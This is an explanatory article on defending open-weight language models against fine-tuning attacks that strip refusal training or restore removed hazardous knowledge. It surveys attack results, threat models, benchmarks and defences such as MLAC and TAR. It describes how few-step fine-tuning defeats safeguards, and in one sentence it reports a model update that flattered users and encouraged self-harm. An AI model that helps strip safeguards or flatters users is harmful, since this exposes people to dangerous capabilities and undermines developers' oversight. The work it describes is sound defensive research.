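# Adversarial training against fine-tuning attacks on a model's weights

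## Attacking a model through its inputs and through its weights

Adversarial training hardens a machine-learning model by finding attacks that make it misbehave and adjusting it until they no longer work. In the ordinary version, the attack is a hostile input, such as a doctored image or a manipulative prompt. A newer version defends against further training that changes the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further, and a short course of training on disallowed material usually removes the restraints the developer put in. The developer therefore trains a copy of the model as such a user would, then changes the original so that this kind of training has little effect.

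### Weights, fine-tuning and open models

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine the function's behaviour, and θ usually stands for all of them together. Most of the models in this field's experiments have seven or eight billion weights. To train a model, the developer chooses a loss, a quantity that is high when the output is far from the desired one, and computes its gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. A gradient step then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

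Fine-tuning is more of the same, on a model that already works. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change Δθ in the weights:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ is the standing instruction that precedes it, and $a_i$ is the answer the model should learn to give. The negative logarithm is small when the model gives that answer a high probability, so minimising it over the $m$ examples shifts the weights towards producing similar answers. The same procedure can teach a model to summarise contracts or to comply with harmful requests, depending on the examples.

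Adjusting billions of weights takes expensive hardware, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the expense. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 numbers between them, less than one per cent as many. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) names LoRA among the methods that have made models increasingly easy to tamper with.

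Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Makers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, though some sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company runs the training and hosts the result. The company can inspect the examples, test the new model and filter its inputs and outputs. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that these controls no longer apply once the weights are public. Whatever safeguards the developer trained into the weights are then among the few protections left.

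### Two kinds of safeguard and the tests for them

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise a harmful request and decline it. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals or rewards it for refusing. The knowledge needed to answer mostly stays in the model's weights.

Knowledge removal, or unlearning, aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. In a common form, training disrupts the model's internal representation of hazardous texts (the forget set), while a penalty limits changes to its behaviour on ordinary texts (the retain set). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that this is inherently safer, since an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still gets nothing useful. They acknowledge that defenders also lose knowledge they need, particularly in cybersecurity, because much of the science is useful to both attackers and defenders.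 Their proposal was also for closed models, where the company can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and just before serving the model, whereas with open weights the fine-tuning comes after the unlearning.

The usual test of knowledge removal is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of several thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads to or is closely related to the dangerous material, but not the material itself. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into dangerous knowledge.

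A safeguard should not harm a model's other abilities, which researchers check with two general benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU consists of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced its harder successor in *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields and up to ten options each. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) notes that MMLU has become too easy for leading models. It can still show damage in small models, whose scores have room to fall. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured 64% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model used in much of this research. Some papers also use MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversational answers. It detects a loss of fluency that multiple-choice tests can miss.

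There are two main tests of refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of 510 harmful behaviours and a procedure for measuring the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that draw the behaviour out of a model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces StrongREJECT, which puts 313 forbidden prompts to a model and grades each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are.

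Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT score after finding that many highly praised jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) produced willing but useless answers. Fine-tuning attacks raise the same problem. Hossain and colleagues found that when the attacker is allowed to ruin the model's general ability, some of the resulting models look harmful on StrongREJECT but may be too damaged to help anyone. The main comparison in their paper therefore counts only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%.

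### Why a few steps of fine-tuning are enough

An early study by Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. This undid safety training that had used thousands or millions of examples. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less.

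That model is long out of date, but newer models still have the weakness. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, and at least one attack worked on every model. The most effective attack on each model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while staying within the 10% limit on lost ability.

Part of the explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they forced its replies to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, so a few opening words had nearly the same effect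 as safety training. They also compared the two versions' token probabilities on harmful answers, which differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

This makes refusal easy to undo, for a reason visible in the fine-tuning loss. The loss of a whole answer is the sum of the losses of its tokens:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

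where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$. A refusal-trained model finds a compliant opening very unlikely, so the first terms are large and so are their gradients. The earliest steps of an attack therefore fall hardest on the few tokens that carry the refusal. Once the opening has flipped, the rest of the answer follows much as it would have in the base model. In this experiment, with 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate went from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

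In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. Attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was comparable whether the examples conflicted strongly with the safety training, barely conflicted with it or were chosen at random. In the intermediate layers, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying overtook it before the output. The researchers propose that safety training adds a narrow route from recognizing harm to declining, and that fine-tuning disturbs this route but leaves the recognition intact. Consistent with this, a fixed refusal-style opening halved attack success without changing the weights.

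Harmful data may change the model more deeply. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to shift the internal directions associated with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both with LoRA and with another parameter-efficient method. The two findings concern different training data and need not conflict. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that fine-tuning can damage safety even if it begins by moving the weights at right angles to every direction that matters for safety, because the curvature of the loss bends the path as training continues. If this is right, a defence that accounts only for an attacker's first step will miss much of the danger.

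Unlearning has proved hardly more robust. Che and colleagues attacked eight unlearning methods with at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. The attacks restored more than 30 percentage points on WMDP for every method that had kept the model useful, and a single step restored more than 25 for six of the eight. The hazardous knowledge, or most of what a model needs to reconstruct it, had evidently survived unlearning. For both kinds of safeguard, then, a short training run can remove the safeguard from the released weights. A developer who wants removal to take more training has to include that goal in the training objective.

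### From perturbed inputs to perturbed weights

The standard mathematics for training against an attacker comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

An input $x$ with correct label $y$ comes from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, chosen from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ to maximize the loss $L$. The developer chooses the weights θ to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is typically the set of changes that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

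The developer can't solve the inner problem exactly, so they approximate it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times around single images and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that the search approximates the true worst case well, at least among attacks that use gradients. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their best network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%.

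In the weight version, the attacker perturbs θ and leaves $x$ alone. Write attack(θ) for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them, which is the θ + Δθ of the fine-tuning formula. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\text{attack}\in\mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss, which is measured on the attacked copy and is low when that copy is still safe. The second is measured on the original weights and is low when the model has kept its ordinary abilities. The image formula doesn't need a second term because getting the label right is the whole task. Without the second term here, a developer could resist every attack by overwriting the weights with noise, which would also destroy the model's abilities.

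Nobody can search all possible fine-tuning runs for the worst. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, who applied the idea to language models under the name TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), replace the maximum with an average over a sample of attacks $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

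The two λ's set how much each goal counts, and the two $\mathcal{D}$'s are the data on which the developer measures them. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because it averages where the earlier formula took the worst case, and because the simulated attacker minimizes its own fine-tuning loss, which need not be the exact opposite of the developer's.

Attacks on images and attacks on weights have similar formulas but differ in several ways that matter when building a defence. One is that a weight change Δθ persists and affects every later prompt, including harmful requests quite unlike the training examples, whereas an input perturbation δ spoils the answer to one input and leaves the model unchanged.

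The set of allowed attacks is also harder to define. A doctored image has to pass for the original, so it makes sense to limit how far it can differ. An attacker who fine-tunes a model has no reason to care how far the weights move as long as the result is useful, so the limit has to be on effort. This attack budget covers the number of steps, the amount of data and computing power, and the number of attempts. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as an example, and exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of training the model, since such attackers could train their own without safeguards. Within the budget, the attacker can choose the learning rate, the optimiser and the examples, so the defence has to hold across all of those choices. Qi and colleagues, in their paper on durability, compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 label certifies only that a safe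 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Simulating an attack on the weights also takes more computation than simulating one on an image. An image attack requires a short series of gradients for that image, while a weight attack requires the developer to run a small training job on a copy of the model, 64 steps long in TAR's case, and repeat it as the original changes. The calculation is also complicated, because the attacked weights depend on θ through all those steps. A real attacker has an easier task, because they need to succeed only once. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks took less computation than the leading methods of searching for a hostile prompt.

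In both formulas the attacker moves second, against weights the developer has already fixed. After release, a company that serves a closed model can watch for new kinds of hostile prompts and retrain, but a developer that has published the weights can no longer change the copies attackers hold. Attackers can study those weights for as long as it takes and use methods that did not exist when the developer chose $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$.

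### Latent adversarial training

Between the prompt and the weights lie the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes afresh for each input on the way to an answer. Latent adversarial training perturbs these. If $f$ is the part of the network that turns a text into activations and $g$ the part that turns activations into an output, the developer trains against

$$L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\ y\big) \quad\text{instead of}\quad L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\ y\big)$$

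Latent adversarial training is appealing partly because it is general. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to defend against failures for which they had no triggering examples, reasoning that a model's internal concepts are a more compact target than the space of all possible texts. Their attacker only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had the attacker find the perturbation, within a fixed distance, that made a particular harmful answer most likely, and then trained the model to refuse despite it.

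Perturbing activations also takes far less computation than searching for hostile prompts. Text comes in discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. Activations are continuous, so the method from image recognition applies directly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it took nine times the computation of plain refusal training, compared with 6,558 times for a method that generates adversarial prompts during training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. It succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after further refusal training, and 6.8% when they added perturbations of the activations and of the input's numerical encoding. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

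An attack on activations is a form of tampering because it reaches inside the model, but its min-max formula is closer to the one for attacks on images. The bound is a distance, the perturbation lasts for one prompt, and the weights do not change. Robustness to these attacks therefore does not guarantee robustness to fine-tuning, though the two may be related. When Sheshadri and colleagues added attacks on activations to existing unlearning methods, the resulting models needed more examples to relearn what they had lost.

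## Choosing which attacker to defend against

Before training, a developer has to decide which attacks belong in the set $\mathcal{A}$ of the min-max formula. Security researchers call this decision a threat model. It describes who the attacker is, what they can access, what they want and what resources they have. The training loop then simulates that attacker, and the developer can claim resistance only to attackers of that kind.

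### Who runs the fine-tuning

A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can harden the model beforehand, add safety examples while training it on the customer's data, and repair the result before serving it. A developer who publishes the weights can only harden them before release, as Hossain and colleagues point out. Defences built for open weights are therefore useful in both settings, but many built for hosted services don't protect open weights.

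The attacks differ as well. A customer of a tuning service has to get harmful examples past the company's checks, so attacks on such services disguise them or mix a few into harmless data. When Hossain and colleagues ran attacks of this type on open-weight models, they used only harmful data, because nobody inspects what people do on their own machines. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) notes that someone with the weights can also change the model's architecture and the loss function. A customer of a service has to use the company's training procedure.

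Mistakes are also harder to correct in open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

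### Accident or malice

Some people weaken a safeguard unintentionally, when fine-tuning a model on ordinary data for an ordinary purpose makes it refuse less. In their paper on durability, Qi and colleagues call protecting these users an average-case safety problem, in which a defence succeeds if the safeguard survives most ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping a malicious user is a worst-case security problem, in which the defence fails if even one of many attempts gets past it.

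A defence can do well on one problem and badly on the other. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weak LoRA attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, which is closer to a contaminated dataset than to a determined attacker. Tuning one of them, Booster, lowered the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 on both models tested to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After a full-strength LoRA attack, the score was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

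There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied defences that slow down fine-tuning. Their own method provably slows standard training when nobody is trying to get round it. But they also proved that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore the original speed, with only a linear increase in the model's size. This result covers a broad class of defences, including theirs, and they conclude that stopping informed attackers will require methods that don't rely on slowing training.

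*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists four conditions for a good defence: it resists harmful training, preserves the model's existing abilities, works against harmful data the defender never saw, and lets people fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as fast as before. The last condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But without it, honest users would have a reason to break the defence, and anyone else could then use their methods.

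### How much the attacker can spend

Let $H$ be a measure of harmfulness, φ the highest level the developer will accept, and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps of harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes two goals, which amount to

$$\text{strong resistance: } H(\theta_t)\le\varphi \ \text{ for all } t \qquad\qquad \text{weak resistance: } H(\theta_t)\le\varphi \ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

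Strong resistance would hold against an attacker with unlimited fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues consider this unattainable because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and practical defences can only make doing so more laborious. That leaves weak resistance, for which the developer has to choose $T$, the number of steps the defence should withstand.

The choice depends on who is likely to attack the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published tricks. Skilled developers have one machine and public tools such as LoRA. Professional teams can fine-tune all the weights and build systems around the model. Well-resourced actors have data, money and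 computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

The relevant budget is that of the most capable attacker willing to share the result, not that of the typical user, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues qualify this for the largest models, which take so much hardware to fine-tune and run that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

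OpenAI described an attacker near the top of this range before it released the gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect data in a hazardous field, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. The attacker wants to stop the model refusing and to make it better at biology or cybersecurity than it was at release. The second aim matters for a defender because a model that has lost all its hazardous knowledge can still be taught some again. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks for tests of "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which leaves each developer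 to decide what is reasonable.

Most defences are tested against attackers with far smaller budgets. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best defences resisted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker Wallace and colleagues considered could spend at least ten thousand times as much, though on a much larger model than most of these experiments used.

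Steps are also a poor unit for measuring an attacker's budget, since a step can process two examples or two hundred. Researchers count steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and there is no standard. Money might be the natural measure, although it leaves out the labour of collecting harmful data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that labour is. Until there is a standard, a developer would do best to state the budget in several units and include the number of attempts.

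### Whether the attacked model must stay useful

The 10% limit on lost ability that Hossain and colleagues set is also part of a threat model. Without this limit, the full fine-tuning attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Raising the limit to 20% made the attacks look more successful, especially on two of the smaller Qwen models.

MMLU-Pro is a rough measure of usefulness, but when it fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming did too in 79 to 89% of cases. Hossain and colleagues present the limit as a practical precaution and accept that an attack might succeed without meeting it. For instance, someone who wants abusive messages has little use for a model's knowledge of chemistry. But a model that has lost most of its reasoning is a much smaller threat when the attacker wants help with a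 weapon.

Whether an attack must produce useful answers to count as successful matters most for self-destruction defences, which let harmful fine-tuning go ahead but make it ruin the model. If any compliant answer counts as a success for the attacker, such a defence fails even when it works as intended. A developer who chooses this kind of defence therefore has to include the usefulness of answers in the threat model from the start.

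### A claim with limits

Put together, these decisions give a claim that somebody else can test. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be the attacks that fit within a budget $B$, $U$ a measure of general ability, and ε the share of that ability an attacker can afford to lose. The developer claims that

$$\text{for every attack in } \mathcal{A}_B:\quad H(\text{attack}(\theta))\le\varphi \quad\text{or}\quad U(\text{attack}(\theta)) < (1-\varepsilon)\,U(\theta)$$

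This means that no attack within the budget produces a model that is both harmful and useful. When $H$ is StrongREJECT, $U$ is MMLU-Pro and ε is 0.1, this condition is close to the test Hossain and colleagues applied.

The TL-15 safe rating is a claim of the same form. It covers only a specified attacker using specified tools for 15 minutes. Buyers still find it useful because they can compare that attacker with the burglars they expect. Qi and colleagues ask developers to be equally specific about their safeguards. A developer who claims in general terms that a safeguard is durable has to test it against every change an attacker could make to the weights. A developer who limits the claim to named tools has fewer attacks to test, but must search thoroughly for attacks that use them. If LoRA is one of the named tools and it breaks the defence, the claim is false, however many other attacks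 failed.

In one respect, the comparison with safes overstates how well models are protected, because a delay that is valuable in a safe may be worth very little in a model. Fifteen minutes of resistance is worth paying for in a safe because an alarm may bring someone in that time, and a burglar who opens one safe has opened only that one. Nobody interrupts an attacker who is working on downloaded weights, and one success can serve everyone who downloads the result.

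Evidence also suggests that defences become specific to the attacker they were trained against. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that prepare a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, changing one feature of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the fine-tuning method, or the starting weights. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the defended model learned the forbidden ability almost as well as an undefended one. Most of the experiments used image generators and classifiers, with some on language models, so the size of the effect for text is less certain. The results still suggest that a claim of protection deserves little trust for attacks it wasn't tested against, even if they seem only slightly different.

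### Whether resisting hostile prompts is enough

Simulating fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so a developer might hope that a model that withstands every known hostile prompt will also withstand tampering. Che and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of these two kinds of resistance. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods for removing knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions at even intervals during each training run. A model released by the makers of TAR brought the total to 65. They also used nine existing models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them.

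Each model then faced 11 attacks. Five worked through the input, using either hostile text found by search or a prompt written by a person. Six were tampering attacks: two perturbed the model's activations while it answered, one deleted the least important weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one of them on harmless text only. None of the study's own training runs included the input attacks, so these could stand in for prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

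To compare the methods, Che and colleagues gave each a score that rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost ability. With $W$ for accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, $U$ for general ability, $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the altered one,

$$S(M')=\frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-W(\text{random guessing})}$$

A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. Half of $U$ comes from MT-Bench and the rest from MMLU and another set of exam questions. The table gives the best version of each method, with WMDP accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

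| Method | Score $S$ | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference (raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set) | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU (disrupts activations on hazardous text) | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Representation noising (pushes those activations towards random noise) | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
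| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (turns those activations at right angles to their old direction) | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J (projects activations so as to harm answers on the forget set) | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Robustness to prompts is not enough for open weights, as representation rerouting shows most clearly. The best input attack raised the model's accuracy by only two points, to 28%, so a developer who tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering restored accuracy to 66%, close to the original 70%. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it left the model nearly useless for conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original.

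According to the paper's main text, every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps, but the appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because so much knowledge came back after a single step.

The results are also relevant to closed models, whose users can only send prompts. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that best account for the variation in gains from all 11 attacks on all 65 models. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, which suggests that a model's vulnerability to one attack helps predict its vulnerability to others. The five input attacks had especially similar results, while the two harmful fine-tuning attacks differed from the rest.

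Some tampering attacks help predict which models a new prompt will break. Fine-tuning on harmless text, deleting weights and perturbing internal numbers all worked better on models that were weaker against prompts. Harmful fine-tuning was less useful for predicting how models ranked against prompts, but it was a stronger attack. The better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the models' developers had no access to, on 60 models.

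A company that keeps its weights private can fine-tune its own copy before deployment and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might draw out of the model. Adding tampering results to input results also improved predictions of how well the worst input attack would succeed. When the prediction used four attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Predictions for average input attacks did not consistently improve. If the company sells fine-tuning, or a thief takes the weights, the tampering result directly measures the danger.

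The correlation doesn't show that prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness. Both may work better where a method has removed less knowledge, in which case training a model to resist one might not help against the other. The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit either, as the five exceptions to the institute's attack show. It could also greatly overstate the risk to a closed model, because the 38-point gap between prompts and tampering on representation rerouting may reflect real protection against attackers who can only send prompts.

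Nearly all of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs on one base model, so Che and colleagues decline to treat their significance figures as formal tests. Fine-tuning again beat the input attacks on eight of the nine refusal models, but there was no clear correlation between the two. Tampering results did correlate with the success of a private multi-turn attack, though they did not generally exceed it. The predictions also carried over poorly from WMDP to a different test of hazardous biology, so a company would have to repeat the exercise for each kind of harm it worries about.

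Defences aimed only at fine-tuning can fail against tampering that involves no training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports from tests on three open-weight models.

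## The training loop, step by step

Once the developer has chosen an attacker to train against, training runs in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates the attack on a copy of the model, and the outer loop updates the original weights.

### Task blocking and MLAC

The approach goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), which Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues first circulated in 2022. They wanted to release a model that stays good at its intended tasks but is so hard to adapt to a particular harmful task that an attacker would do as well to start from an untrained network. They called this goal task blocking, and a model that meets it a self-destructing model.

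The second name no longer fits current usage, because the method isn't meant to ruin the model's general ability. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences and places this method among those that try to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour at all.

Let $M$ be performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ a dataset of $n$ examples, $\theta^r$ a set of random weights, and $\mathcal{F}$ the fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try. The attacker's benefit from having the released weights is

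$$\mathcal{E}^n_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r,D_n)\big)$$

Blocking succeeds when this difference is zero or less. Henderson and colleagues also defined a compute version, which measures how much compute the released weights save an attacker trying to reach a given level of performance, but they tested only the data version. The standard suits narrow tasks such as sorting texts into categories, which a network can learn from scratch. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand examples can't hold a conversation, so later work on large models instead tests whether the attacked model stays below some level of harm.

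Their algorithm is Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC). It divides the model into a body, with weights θ, and small output layers called heads, one for the desired task and one for the harmful task. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the body and the harmful head for $K$ steps on harmful data. After each step $k$, fresh harmful examples give a loss $\ell^h_k$, which is low when the attack is going well. The developer also computes the loss $\ell^d$ of the original body on the desired task, and then updates the body:

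$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell^d-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^h_k\Big)$$

Here η is the learning rate of the outer loop. The minus sign inside the brackets means the update raises the attacker's loss, averaged over the whole run, while lowering the loss on the desired task. The harmful head and the attacker's learning rate are updated in the opposite direction, so the simulated attacker improves as the body becomes harder to attack.

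When the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model can reach a very high loss by getting every answer wrong. But it still contains the information, and an attacker can recover it just by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore refit a final linear layer in the attacker's favour before they measure the loss, which removes any benefit from swapped labels.

The researchers tested MLAC on professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Identifying profession was the desired task, and identifying gender was the task to block. Pronouns made gender so easy to identify that even an untrained model passed 90% accuracy after ten examples, so the researchers replaced them all with "they" and "their". The model was BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and training took 50,000 outer steps. The attacker then had 50 attempts to find the best learning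 rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. To give the attacker a deliberate advantage, the researchers let it pick the best attempt using the same data that determined the final score. They repeated this search six times with different random seeds and data.

At every dataset size, the blocked model was about as hard to adapt as an untrained one. An older method, which hides gender from an attacker who never fine-tunes the body, made no difference. That method is equivalent to MLAC with $K=0$ and no refitted layer, so its failure is good evidence that the inner loop matters. Training with 16 inner steps kept the attacker's results near those from an untrained model, even in attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The refitted layer helped only slightly. The model still identified professions well, and after fine-tuning it beat ordinary BERT-tiny, though MLAC had already trained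 it on that task.

This was a small demonstration on one harmful task that the developers knew in advance and had data for. The attacker could not add adapter layers, such as LoRA. Henderson and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could reset part of the network and relearn the task, though this would lose some of the benefit of the pretrained model.

### TAR, line by line

Tamirisa and colleagues took the two loops to a model with eight billion weights. TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. Each round of the outer loop then goes as follows:

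1. Draw a batch of harmful examples that the simulated attacker will not train on, and set the tamper-resistance gradient $g_{\text{TR}}$ to zero.
2. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
3. Evaluate the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, compute its gradient, and add the result to $g_{\text{TR}}$.
4. Draw a batch of ordinary text and compute the gradient of the retain loss, $g_{\text{retain}}$, on the original weights.
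5. Discard the copy and update the original weights with both gradients.

The last line in symbols is

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{TR}}+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,g_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds to protect knowledge removal and 100 to protect refusal. The longer run included 48,000 simulated attack steps, 64 per round.

For refusal, the initial safeguard was Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing safety training. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a method they call Random Mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model to align its activations on forget-set text with those vectors while still predicting ordinary text well.

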